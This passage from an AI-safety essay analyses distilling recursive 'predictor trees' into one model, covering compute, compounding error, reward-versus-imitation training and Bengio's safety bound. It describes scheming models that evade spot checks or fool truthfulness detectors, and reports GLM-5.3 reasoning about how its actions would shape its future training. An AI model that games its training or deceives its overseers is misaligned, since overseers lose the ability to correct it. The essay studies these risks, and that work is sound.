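|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 210,000 | 187 | 1,130 |
| 6 | 420,000 | 23,437 | 18 |
| 7 | 490,000 | 117,187 | 5 |
| 10 | 700,000 | 14,648,437 | 1 |

For a shallow tree, distillation saves compute only if many people will ask similar questions. At depth 10, making the labels takes less than a twentieth of the calls in one run of the tree, so on these assumptions distilling the tree would take less compute than using it once. The user also waits for one call instead of at least 21 in sequence.

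Updating the weights also takes compute. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as reading it. If each training example is as long as a call, one pass over the labels raises the break-even point at depth 6 from 18 queries to 26, and ten passes raise it to about 95. In practice, fine-tuning a small model is cheap. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a model of 8 billion parameters that learned, by imitating a much larger model, to call itself on parts of a problem. Its training took 300 steps of 64 examples each and 48 hours on an H100, a common data-centre chip, which would cost $144 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. This model still makes recursive calls when it answers, so the example doesn't show how much removing the tree saves.

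The assumption of 10,000 labels per round is much less certain. If the model needed a million, the labels would cost $1.3 million and the break-even point would be about 1,800 queries. The number needed depends on how hard the tree's answers are to learn, and there is little evidence on this for the open-ended questions that people would want a deep tree to answer.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic tasks. One was the list of 64 assignments described earlier. The other four were applying a permutation up to 63 times, adding up a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding the root of the tree containing a given point. The problems started small, and the program made them larger whenever the model could predict 85 per cent of the current labels.

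A hand-written algorithm split the questions in place of the human. A second model learned to imitate this algorithm, using between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per task, and then took over most of the splitting and combining. The program generated labels and trained both models in parallel rather than in separate rounds, so the main model was always learning from a slightly better version of itself.

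The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers, which needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification required about twice as much computation per question. Generating a label took between 3 and 10 calls to each of the two models, but the program reused each label about ten times, so generating it took roughly as much computation as training on it.

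These results show that the loop can work when the model starts from random weights and nobody supplies the correct answers to its training questions. But the tasks were unusually favourable, because they all had exact answers, the algorithm always had a valid split available, and the simplest questions, such as the value of a single assignment, received correct answers automatically. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world problems.

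Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition after training. They see an advantage in not requiring the finished model to follow it, because solving the parts of a problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the whole. In the assignments task, for example, a model that looks at the whole list can avoid the tree's repeated work. But without the decomposition, there is no readable record of how the model reached its answer.

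### Distilling a debate into one model

Recent work has distilled language-model systems that use many calls, though most of these systems are shallow. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distilled a debate in which five copies of a model answered the same question, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers for up to three rounds. Another agent then summarised the result, so one question could take 16 calls. Distilling this debate, like distilling a tree, means getting one call to do the work of many, although the debate is not a tree because no agent splits the question.

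The student models, which learned from the debates, had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues compared three ways of training them. The simplest was to fine-tune the student on reasoning that had led to a correct answer. Another trained it on several different lines of reasoning for the same question. The most elaborate trained a separate model to score individual steps of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to raise the student's scores.

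On average, distillation improved a single model's performance by 4.8 per cent, which left it only slightly behind the full debate while using one call instead of as many as 16. Training a student of 8 billion parameters took only about 6 hours on one H100 with the simplest method, or about 20 hours on eight with reinforcement learning. These figures exclude the debates that produce the training labels. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has 7,473 training questions, so labelling them all at 16 calls each would take about 120,000 calls. The student would have to answer around 8,000 queries to save that many calls, or about 7,500 if it is so much smaller than the debaters that its own calls use almost no compute.

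The gains averaged 4 to 6 per cent on tests that matched the training data and 1 to 3 per cent on others. Some students got worse. The smallest fell from 41.9 to 32.4 per cent on GSM8K after the simplest method trained it on debates about medical exam questions. A student of 8 billion parameters slipped from 88.2 to 86.7 per cent on GSM8K even after learning from GSM8K debates, which were between copies of a model four times its size. With reinforcement learning, the method that went furthest beyond imitation, no student fell below its starting score in any of the combinations that Luo and colleagues list.

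Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the correct answers alone, without reasoning. This lowered Llama3-8B's score on GSM8K from 75.3 to 63.6 per cent, even though the training questions came from GSM8K. Errors in the labels cannot explain the drop, because the answers were correct. Training a language model on only a tree's final answers could therefore make it less accurate too. The distilled model could instead learn to write out some reasoning before it answers, which would reduce the saving only a little. A call ten times as long would cost 32 cents, still far below $750.

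The study is limited as evidence about predictor trees for two reasons. It kept only reasoning that reached the known correct answer, but the questions people would most want a deep tree to answer have no answer key. It also distilled each debate once, whereas a deep tree requires the model to learn from labels that depend on its own earlier training.

Whether a distilled system keeps its accuracy can also depend on how accuracy is measured. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Multi-Agent to Single-Agent*, turned multi-agent workflows for data analysis into skills, which are packages of resources and guidance for a single agent. On the same problems of estimating causes and effects, adding guidance from the original workflow raised the agent's score for choosing the right method by 19.6 points but lowered its score for the accuracy of its numbers by 10.3 points.

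### Errors that build up over rounds

Suppose that in each round the model fails to reproduce what it was taught with probability e, the imitation error. Let E_r be the probability that, after r rounds, its answer differs from that of a full tree of depth r. A label in the next round depends on b of these answers. In the worst case, a single wrong subanswer always spoils the label, so the label is wrong with probability at most b·E_r. Imitating it adds another e:

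E_(r+1) ≤ b·E_r + e

Before the first round the model is the predictor at the leaves, so E_0 = 0. With b = 5, the limit grows from e to 6e, 31e, 156e, 781e and finally 3,906e. In general,

E_d ≤ e(b^d − 1)/(b − 1)

The fraction is the number of internal nodes in the tree, which are the nodes where it splits a question. So in the worst case, one call to the distilled model carries as much risk of error as a separate act of imitation at every internal node.

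To guarantee a final error below 1 per cent, e would have to be below about 1 in 390,000. Testing a model on 10,000 fresh labels per round could not establish this, since even a perfect score would show only that e is probably below 3 in 10,000. If e were 3 in 10,000, the limit on the final error would be above 1, so it would guarantee nothing.

Real errors may grow much more slowly, because a wrong subanswer doesn't always change the conclusion. If it does so with probability q, the multiplier in each round is qb instead of b. With q at one half, the depth-6 limit falls from 3,906e to about 162e, and with q at one fifth, it falls to 6e. The limit grows exponentially with depth only if q is above 1/b. In arithmetic, q is close to 1, since one wrong digit usually ruins the result. A judgement that weighs five considerations may well stay the same despite a mistake about one of them, although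 doubling the traffic estimate would change the verdict on the bridge.

The calculation also assumes that e holds for the subquestions in the tree. Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions must cover these subquestions as well as the questions users care about. A model could have a low average error and still be wrong about nearly every upkeep cost if upkeep costs were rare in training.

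In the 2018 experiments, accuracy fell slightly with each level of depth. Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, offer a closer parallel with language models. They taught a model to add numbers of up to six digits, then trained it on longer sums using its own answers. To add two longer numbers, the model removed the last digits one pair at a time and guessed the full answer after each step. It was then trained to give the majority answer directly. This worked for 22 rounds and reached 29 digits with at least 98 per cent accuracy, before accumulated errors ended the training.

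Each step in that experiment leads to only one smaller sum. With b = 1, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so addition is a much easier test than a tree with five branches. Training still needed a safeguard against errors, so Zhang and Parkes had the model solve many equivalent versions of each problem and discarded answers that didn't mostly agree. They report that unchecked errors usually ruin this kind of training within a few rounds.

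*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) measured how much filtering helps. In each round, the models labelled slightly harder problems and trained on the results, without splitting the problems into separate calls. On multiplication, a model that started with five-digit numbers and used every label got 13.7 per cent of six-digit problems right after seven rounds. The researchers then trained five models and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. This raised the accuracy of the labels from 31 to 93.3 per cent for products of a five-digit and a six-digit number. With both this vote and a filter that removed suspiciously short answers, the models multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly by round 31.

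Lee and colleagues also deliberately added false labels. The models tolerated some error before their performance collapsed, and they tolerated more after 20 rounds than after 5. Random wrong answers did less harm than errors with a pattern, such as missing digits. This suggests that a model can be more accurate than its labels if their mistakes are hard to learn. That is less likely to help a predictor tree, because a predicted economist who underestimates upkeep will probably do so in much the same way each time.

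Making five times as many labels would raise the break-even point in the depth-6 example from 18 queries to about 90, which is a small drawback. Deciding when two paragraphs agree is the harder problem.

### When a tree will not compress

Even with a perfect filter, the distilled model might not be able to reach the depth-6 tree's answer in one call, because it would have to do so with about 1/23,000 of the computation.

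Distillation can often save compute because much of the tree's work is repetition or has a shortcut. An economist who has studied a thousand bridges can judge the next one without redoing all the calculations. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* treats significant compression as necessary to keep the compute for training amplification manageable. It adds that imitation would reach HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. A real training run produces an approximation whose quality depends on the question.

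Some questions have no known shortcut. Suppose that exactly one of 15,625 keys opens an encrypted file, and that each leaf of the tree tries one key, so the tree finds the right one. In the first round of distillation, the model has to learn to try five keys in a single call, which might be possible. In the second round it has to try 25, and by the sixth, all 15,625. At some round the work no longer fits into one call, and the imitation error jumps from a small number to nearly 1. More labels would not reduce the error, because knowing the key to one file doesn't help the model find the key to the next.

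Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, argues that we should not expect arbitrary neural networks to distil into simpler models, because distillation has to exploit some structure in the original. He proves that if the simpler kind of model can match the original to any accuracy, the number of examples needed for an error of at most ε, with failure probability δ, grows only as log(1/δ)/ε, however complicated the original is. For the error of 1 in 390,000 that the worst case requires, that is on the order of a million examples per round. The theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find the simpler model. If a perfect match is impossible, getting as close as the simpler kind of model allows can take many more examples, and in some cases no finite number is enough.

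Experiments with language models have also had mixed results. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models to directly give answers that they had previously reached through intermediate steps. For several multi-step methods, the distilled models did better than the original models answering directly, and used less computation than the full method. But according to The Decoder, the approach failed for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Lee and colleagues likewise found that models trained on multiplication without the intermediate steps did too poorly on longer numbers to begin teaching themselves.

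A user could detect this kind of failure by comparing the distilled model's outputs with fresh labels after each round, and could stop adding levels when the error jumps. Without this check, the failure would be easy to miss, because a model that can no longer search for the key can still output a key of the right length.

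## Is the distilled model still a predictor?

The safety case for a predictor tree depends on the model only predicting text. Distillation trains that model further on answers the tree produced, so the case applies to the distilled model only if it still only predicts text. The properties most directly affected are fixed weights and having no stake in consequences, because both depend on what training does.

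### Fixed weights

Distillation changes the weights, so the fixed-weights property does not hold while it runs. An undistilled tree that underestimates the upkeep of one bridge gives one town a bad verdict, but if thousands of training labels contain the same underestimate, the finished model repeats it to everyone who asks. A scheming character's text can become training data in the same way.

Earlier tests also become less informative. Suppose a laboratory had run the seven million trials needed to show that the original predictor very rarely predicts a misaligned AI. After the first round of training, a different model answers the subquestions, and the trials provide little evidence about that model. Six rounds produce six new models, and the first five supply subanswers for later labels. The laboratory can limit the problem by keeping a frozen copy of the original predictor for all the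 splitting and combining.

After the last round, the weights are fixed again, and new tests stay valid until somebody retrains the model. But the laboratory then has to work out what kind of model it is testing.

### Three models that give the same answers

A distilled model that gives the tree's answer to every training question could still be a predictor, but with a built-in condition. It would predict text as if every question came under a heading like "Notes of an economist with many capable assistants". If c is that condition, the model computes P(y | x, c) for a question x and an answer y without c ever appearing in the context, because training has put c into the weights. The conditioning hypothesis is that fine-tuning produces a model of this kind.

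The simplest case is context distillation. A trainer puts a fixed context in front of many questions, records the model's answers, and then trains the model to give the same answers without the context. The original model already gave those answers when it saw the context, so a predictor with the context built in would fit the data perfectly. A tree's answers are harder to fit this way. If a known context made the original predictor give a depth-6 tree's answers in one call, the tree would be unnecessary. Training therefore has to give the model a new ability as well as build in a context.

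The distilled model could also be an imitator, which answers questions the way the tree does but no longer keeps track of authors, documents or how text comes to exist. Or it could be a goal-directed policy, which gives the tree's answers during training because that serves its own aim.

Training behaviour cannot tell these models apart, because the training loss depends only on the probability q that the model gives to each label:

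L = −Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Models that assign the same probabilities to the labels have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. They may behave differently on inputs unlike the training questions. If a question about the bridge appears below a joke forum's banner, a predictor might still treat the banner as evidence about the author and write a joke. An imitator would probably give a verdict in millions of euros. A goal-directed policy might do the same, unless it inferred from the context that another answer would serve its aim better.

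Testing on unusual inputs can provide some evidence, but Hubinger and colleagues warn against relying on spot checks to contain a deceptive model. Such a model might recognise a check, or answer deceptively on the chance that nobody will check that particular answer.

### What the training data looks like to a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues expect fine-tuning on ordinary data to be mostly harmless, because it continues pre-training. If the original model is a predictor, training it on another thousand reports by transport economists should leave it a predictor with more evidence about how such economists write. Fine-tuning can also supply far more evidence than fits in a context window.

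They are less confident when the data depends on the model's own outputs, or when someone selected it for a reason other than how well it represents the world. In their camera analogy, no camera pointed at the world would have recorded such data. Their example is FeedME, an OpenAI method that fine-tunes a model on outputs selected for high reward. They regard this as essentially the same as reinforcement learning.

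The labels in tree distillation always depend on the model. If the laboratory keeps all of them, they are still an accurate record of the answers a program produced. A predictor could learn to predict that program's output, although this raises the separate problem of self-prediction. Once the laboratory discards the worse answers, the remaining ones no longer show how often the program gives each kind of answer.

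Leaving the labels unfiltered keeps training closer to ordinary prediction, but it risks training the model on worse and worse answers. In the experiments on arithmetic and multiplication, filtering by agreement kept errors from building up over the rounds.

The objection to filtering is not conclusive, because a filter is also a process in the world, and a good enough predictor could learn to predict "answers that passed this laboratory's vote". But we lack a reason to expect the model to learn that interpretation in training when it has seen nothing like it in pre-training.

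### Why a narrow task may not preserve prediction

Even with good data, the task may be too narrow to keep the model a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns which of two texts people prefer and the language model is then trained to write text that the reward model scores highly. They consider the conditioning hypothesis plausible but uncertain for this kind of training, and describe two ways it could fail.

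If the result of training depends strongly on the path it takes, the danger is that training will reuse the planning machinery the predictor already has. At first, the model might use this machinery only to predict a very helpful agent. But the new task no longer requires it to predict poets, forum users or tax forms, so training may remove everything except the planning. The model would then use planning to choose its outputs directly, which would make it an agent instead of a predictor.

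If the path training takes matters little, and training favours the simplest successful model, the danger comes from having to store the condition in the weights during fine-tuning. With a prompt, the user supplies the condition instead. A complicated condition may take more information to store than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what the trainers want. "Answer as a careful economist would after six levels of consultation" is much more complicated than "predict the next word", so distillation weakens the simplicity argument for predictors.

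Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is much more likely to hold if the path training takes affects the final model, because starting from a predictor would then help. Distillation does start from a predictor, but nobody has established how strongly the path matters in this kind of training, so the hypothesis remains a guess for distilled trees too.

Even if the hypothesis is true, we might not know what the model is conditioned on. A model that scores well on helpfulness might be conditioned on "this is a very helpful AI" or on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Similarly, the tree's answers could come from a well-assisted economist, a program that imitates economists, or an AI that gives an economist's answers for now.

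### Imitation, filtering and reward

Whether the distilled model still has no stake in consequences depends on the training method. In the table, T is the distribution of the tree's answers, a(y) is the probability that an answer passes the filter, π₀ is the original predictor, r is the reward, β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from π₀, and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.

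| Method | What training favours | Distribution that training aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Matching the tree's recorded answers | T(y) |
| Filtered imitation | Matching the answers that passed the filter | T(y) · a(y) / Z |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | High reward, close to the original predictor | π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z |
| Reinforcement learning without a penalty | The highest reward | All probability on the best-scoring answers |

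Plain imitation keeps the property almost intact. The label exists before the update, and the loss doesn't depend on anything that happens after somebody reads the model's answer. Unlike in pre-training, the model's answers in one round help make the labels for the next. The loss doesn't reward this influence, but any habit in the subanswers that survives the combining step ends up in the next labels, so the loop can preserve habits that nobody chose.

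Whether filtered imitation leaves the model a predictor depends on the filter. A vote among samples or an answer key fixed in advance doesn't select answers for their effects, but a filter that keeps the answers the town council liked does, and repeated filtering strengthens that selection. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a rosy estimate or a sober one, and the filter passes 90 per cent of rosy estimates and 60 per cent of sober ones. Training on the answers that pass raises the share of rosy estimates from 50 to 60 per cent. If the laboratory repeats this on each new model's answers, after six rounds the ratio of rosy to sober estimates is 1.5⁶, and 92 per cent of estimates are rosy. With enough rounds, filtered imitation gives the same result as unpenalised reinforcement learning.

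Reinforcement learning on the council's approval does not keep the model a predictor, because it explicitly trains the model to choose outputs for the approval they get. Rewarding correct solutions is less harmful in this respect when a program can check them, but it still trains the model to choose outputs by their results. If the model works through many steps, an early output is rewarded for what it causes later.

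Imitation has another advantage over reward when a detector reads a model's internal activity to judge whether it is truthful. A model rewarded for seeming truthful to the detector may learn internal activity that fools it. A second model trained only to copy the first one's text might write the same falsehoods, but its training would not have rewarded it for fooling the detector.

### Reward as a Bayesian update

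The penalty in the table comes from a result that connects reinforcement learning with conditioning. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) start from the observation that plain reward maximisation treats a language model as a policy for choosing the best output. If one text has the highest reward, the best policy always writes that text, even when the reward and exploration are perfect.

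The usual remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from π₀. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

To find the best π, define a target distribution

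π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into J makes the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · D(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π\*, so π\* is the best model under the penalty. The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original predictor as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the evidence.

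For example, suppose the original predictor gives a 10 per cent probability to the verdict that the bridge would pay for itself, and the council gives that verdict a reward of 1 and the opposite verdict 0. The best model then gives the rewarded verdict 23 per cent of the time with β at 1, 45 per cent with β at 0.5, and 99.96 per cent with β at 0.1. Lowering β weakens the penalty, so the reward acts as stronger evidence for the verdict.

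In this example, the "evidence" is only that the council wants a bridge. A preference enters the mathematics in the same way as an observation, so the trained model can have the form of a conditioned predictor and still have a stake in consequences.

The result also rules out very little. For any policy π, setting the reward to β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] makes π itself the target distribution, provided π₀ gives some probability to everything π might write, as language models normally do. Even a deceptive policy's outputs are therefore a Bayesian update of the original predictor under some reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through, so the equivalence does not distinguish predictors from agents either.

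Hubinger and colleagues think that if the result held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the conditioning hypothesis true. That seems too strong, because the proof covers only the probabilities of outputs at the optimum. It doesn't cover how the model computes them, or what the model does on questions where training never came near the optimum.

Real training also departs from the theory. Korbak and colleagues note that the model may be unable to represent the target, and that their account does not yet explain the regular relation other researchers found between reward and distance from the original model. Many developers stop training early instead of relying on a penalty. Hubinger and colleagues do not believe the formal result covers early stopping, although the practical difference may be small.

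They also point to mode collapse, in which a model settles on one kind of successful answer and neglects others that are just as good, although the theoretical optimum would keep them all. They attribute this to the direction of the divergence. Pre-training penalises a model for giving too little probability to what people write, so the model spreads its probability widely. Training on human approval penalises it for writing things people would not write, which it can avoid by writing only a narrow range of things. Plain imitation of a tree uses the same direction as pre-training, so there is less reason to expect it to cause collapse.

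### Whether a safety proof survives distillation

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of training a dangerous predictor. The bound assumes that a guardrail surrounds the predictor and withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the risk of some specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the risk of that harm above a chosen limit.

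They sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase the share in a band. At every step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were instead a billion, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing. The proof is short, so the argument depends mainly on the reasons for thinking that R and C are small.

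They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In their example, for a chatbot to cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail has to miss 100 dangerous turns in each conversation, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and the figure is only an illustration.

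Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training contains no signal that favours one consequence over another. They consider ways of swapping future outcomes that the prior treats as equally likely, and require training to treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. For example, a number might go up or down by 1 at each step, with a published forecast of "up" making "up" more likely. A predictor could use its forecasts to steer the number towards +10. But a predictor that is unaffected by swapping up and down must push just as strongly towards −10 on the other side of zero, so it cannot steer towards +10 from every starting point. It could still steer towards zero, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the condition excludes many hidden aims but not all. They also concede that the condition is hard to verify from a model's behaviour.

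Distillation on tree outputs would break most of the conditions behind these expectations. The first condition is that the predictor is trained from scratch on specially labelled data, not initialised from a pre-trained language model. Distillation starts from such a model, which already contains machinery for predicting planners and deceivers. The laboratory could redefine R as the share of dangerous models among pre-trained ones with the same loss, but the argument from many independent errors would not show that this share is small.

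The data is another problem. A tree's label is a bare statement that the savings fall 60 million euros short. To meet the requirement that claims be labelled as claims, the label would have to record that a certain program gave this answer on a certain date. The model would then learn about the program instead of learning to answer in its place.

Their training objective must also have its only minimum at the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the data, but an imitation objective has its minimum at the tree's outputs. If the tree always underestimates upkeep, a perfectly trained model does too. This also undermines the case for a small C, because if the labels contain errors that fit together, the model is trained to reproduce them, and they no longer have to arise by accident.

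Distillation comes closer to meeting the ban on rewarding consequences. Within a round, plain imitation satisfies the ban because the labels are already fixed, but filtering by the council's approval violates it. Bengio and colleagues also exclude training loops in which a model's own outputs generate its updates, and distillation over several rounds is such a loop. They do allow later observations into the dataset of a new training run, as properly labelled records. Distillation could fit that exception only if each round started afresh and presented earlier answers as claims made by a model.

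Finally, they require training to cover questions about the harm that an answer might do. Thousands of labels about bridges and harbours would include no such questions, although a laboratory could add them. Fixing all of these shortcomings would mean building their predictor instead of distilling a tree. The inequality still holds for the distilled model for some C and R, but their paper gives no reason to think the product is small.

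### Can distillation turn an agent back into a predictor?

Some researchers hope distillation could help with safety. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a capable model that reinforcement learning may have turned into a schemer, which hides its aims and works against its developers. The developers have it produce many examples of its work, remove the suspicious ones, and train the original base model to imitate the rest. This takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning did.

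A more speculative part of the proposal is that the distilled model might predict a range of possible agents instead of being one agent. These agents would all behave alike on the training examples but might differ elsewhere. Redwood Research argues that this could be safer than a single coherent schemer, even if all the agents were schemers. Some would follow poor strategies that people could detect. A schemer that the model only predicts also could not directly control the model's internal activity, and it might not control how the model responds to further training.

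If imitating a schemer's work can produce a mere predictor, the same method would apply directly to a tree whose model learned by reward when to delegate. A tree of plain predictors is a more favourable case because it contains no trained agent, so imitating the answers of a predicted economist has at least as good a chance of producing a mere predictor.

Redwood Research also lists ways the hope could fail. The examples may contain sabotage too subtle for anyone to remove. They may carry so much information about the original model that training on them recreates the same internal structure, even if no single example is bad. The new model may predict the old one so exactly that it reproduces the old model's rare failures. And training may tend to produce schemers whenever it produces a capable enough model, in which case a clean set of examples would not help. The first and last also apply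 to a tree.

A small amount of fine-tuning could still make a predictor dangerous, because the amount of training is a poor measure of danger. To do research that people cannot do, a model must represent why some actions lead to certain outcomes, and choose actions for that reason. Otherwise it could not get past obstacles it had never met. A model that acquires this ability through a little fine-tuning has it just as much as one that needed a lot. In a tree, the program and the predicted people share the planning, whereas the distilled model has to do all of it in one call.

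This does not prove that the distilled model has a goal of its own. A model can predict a chess player's next move by working out how to win, and then predict a player who is trying to lose. A model that can pursue whatever goal the context supplies is not obviously dangerous, unlike one that pursues the same goal in every context. Some people expect the first kind of model to become the second, because conflicting goals get in the way of long projects and training would tend to remove the conflict. No one knows how strong that tendency is. The worry is weakest for shallow trees, whose answers a person could have worked out, but distillation saves the most compute on deep trees.

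### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

Checking calibration is one way to test whether fine-tuned models still predict. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80 per cent of the answers it gives an 80 per cent probability should be correct. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They call this average the expected calibration error.

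In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, using a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They first gave both versions the same plain prompt, to separate the effect of training from that of the chat format. Tuning made all six models more accurate, by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but also raised their calibration error by an average of 13.1 points. The error rose by 2 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and by 32 points for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The chat format added another 2.7 points to the calibration error on average.

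They also found that models assigned higher confidence to an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn instead of the user's. The average increase was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence estimate.

Instruction tuning, like reinforcement learning, can worsen a model's calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found significantly worse calibration after instruction tuning. They studied label smoothing as a remedy for supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example answers much as it does in distillation. Label smoothing gives a little of each label's probability to other possible words. It helped in many settings but much less in some. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that tuned models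 were less well calibrated in every language it tested.

Fine-tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of models on recognising what a user wants, and found that calibration got worse after tuning in five pairs and better in three. One small Qwen2.5 model's calibration error fell from 0.220 to 0.085. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also improved, although it had got worse in the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. The paper's calibration measure is sensitive to the length of the labels, and it can give a good score to a model that is often wrong but never confident. Even so, the effect of fine-tuning on calibration clearly depends on the task.

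Poor calibration is compatible with the conditioning hypothesis. If a fine-tuned model predicts an assistant who always gives the same answer, it should give that answer a probability close to 1, even if the answer is right only 70 per cent of the time. The model would then be overconfident about the facts but well calibrated about what the assistant will say. If the predicted assistant trusts its own answers too much, that would also explain why it matters whose turn an answer appears in.

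For a distilled tree, the more useful test is to run the full tree several times on each new question and compare how often it gives each answer with the model's probabilities. If six runs out of ten give the answer that the bridge would lose money, a faithful imitator should assign that answer a probability of about 60 per cent. Training on the majority answer would push this probability towards 100 per cent, removing information about the tree's uncertainty. A close match would show that the model still tracks the tree, but not whether it is an imitator or a predictor with a built-in condition.

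### Personas

Research on personas, the characters a model can write as, gives the conditioning hypothesis more support. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed the same year. On this account, pre-training teaches a model many characters because writing as them helps it predict text. Later training shifts most of the probability to one of them, the helpful assistant, without removing the others. This is close to conditioning, except that training changes the model's weights instead of its context.

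*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested a consequence of this view by fine-tuning models on third-person stories about human characters. The stories gave no direct evidence about the assistant, but the characters' traits and behaviour could still transfer to it. For instance, if friendly, helpful people in the stories talked about crows in response to some trigger, the assistant might start doing so too. We would expect this transfer from a predictor that treats the assistant as one more character and the stories as evidence about characters like it, but there is no obvious reason to expect it from a system that has only learned to produce certain answers.

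*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could read emotional content from the internals of base models as accurately as from those of tuned models. Tuning rearranged the representation of emotion but did not create it. This fits the idea that fine-tuning selects from what pre-training built. It fits equally well with the worry that the tuned model is an agent made out of parts of a predictor, since such an agent would also contain the predictor's representations.

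These findings would be only partly reassuring even if the persona account were right. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view on which later training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers rather than from any single one. The assistant could then value things nobody intended. A distilled model might likewise combine an economist's arithmetic with attitudes from different sources, even though each call in the tree predicted a single careful person.

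### Reasoning about training

The clearest recent evidence that a model's lack of stake in consequences may not last comes from models trained with reinforcement learning. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety laboratory Apollo Research, reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later training. For example, it considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely in future, and took this into account in deciding what to do. The researchers noticed this reasoning while reading transcripts of ordinary tests. They had not tried to elicit it, and the tests did not mention training.

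In these examples the model appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and avoid having its goals changed. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the model developed this habit during reinforcement learning, where it had learned to reason about what would earn reward. OpenAI similarly reports that, by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, some of its own models reasoned so elaborately about tests and rewards that it was hard to tell whether they believed they were in training.

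A defender of the conditioning hypothesis could reply that GLM-5.3 was predicting an AI character who thinks about its own training, since many published texts describe such characters. We can't tell from the transcripts whether this is right. It may not matter much for safety, because either way the model chose an output partly for its effect on future weights. Having no stake in consequences was supposed to prevent this behavior, which is most dangerous when the weights can still change.

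Both reports concern reinforcement learning, so they are stronger evidence against distilling a tree by reward than against distilling it by plain imitation. But a model trained by imitation will also learn this kind of reasoning if the tree's labels contain it. Højmark and Newman urge developers to search the text that models produce during training for such reasoning. A laboratory that distils a tree can search the labels in each round before training the model on them.

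## Whom does the model predict once its own outputs are fed back to it?

From the first combining call of a predictor tree onwards, the model's input includes its own outputs, and distillation then trains the model on such outputs. Either could lead it to predict an AI instead of a human.

### Reused outputs in an undistilled tree

Hubinger and colleagues consider a plan in which a predictor writes a year's worth of research, and the user adds it to the next context as if it already existed, then asks for another year's worth. People are much less likely to do a year's research overnight than in a year. Each repetition therefore makes the context less probable, while the chance that a misaligned AI already exists and has faked everything stays about the same. They conclude that this rules out most methods that split up a problem and feed the answers back in, which would include predictor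 trees.

The earlier formula m / (m + h) gives the misaligned AI's share of the prediction. Suppose m is 1 in 10,000, and a problem needs two results that humans would each produce with probability 1 in 1,000. If one call asks for both, h is one in a million and the AI's share is 99 per cent. If two separate calls ask for one result each, the share is 9 per cent in each call, and the chance that at least one call predicts the AI is 17 per cent. But if the second call's context contains the first result, and that result is still as unlikely to have come from humans, h for the second call is one in a million again and the share returns to 99 per cent, which removes the benefit of splitting the problem.

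*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* shows that conditioning on an event that would occur naturally with probability x multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by up to 1/x.
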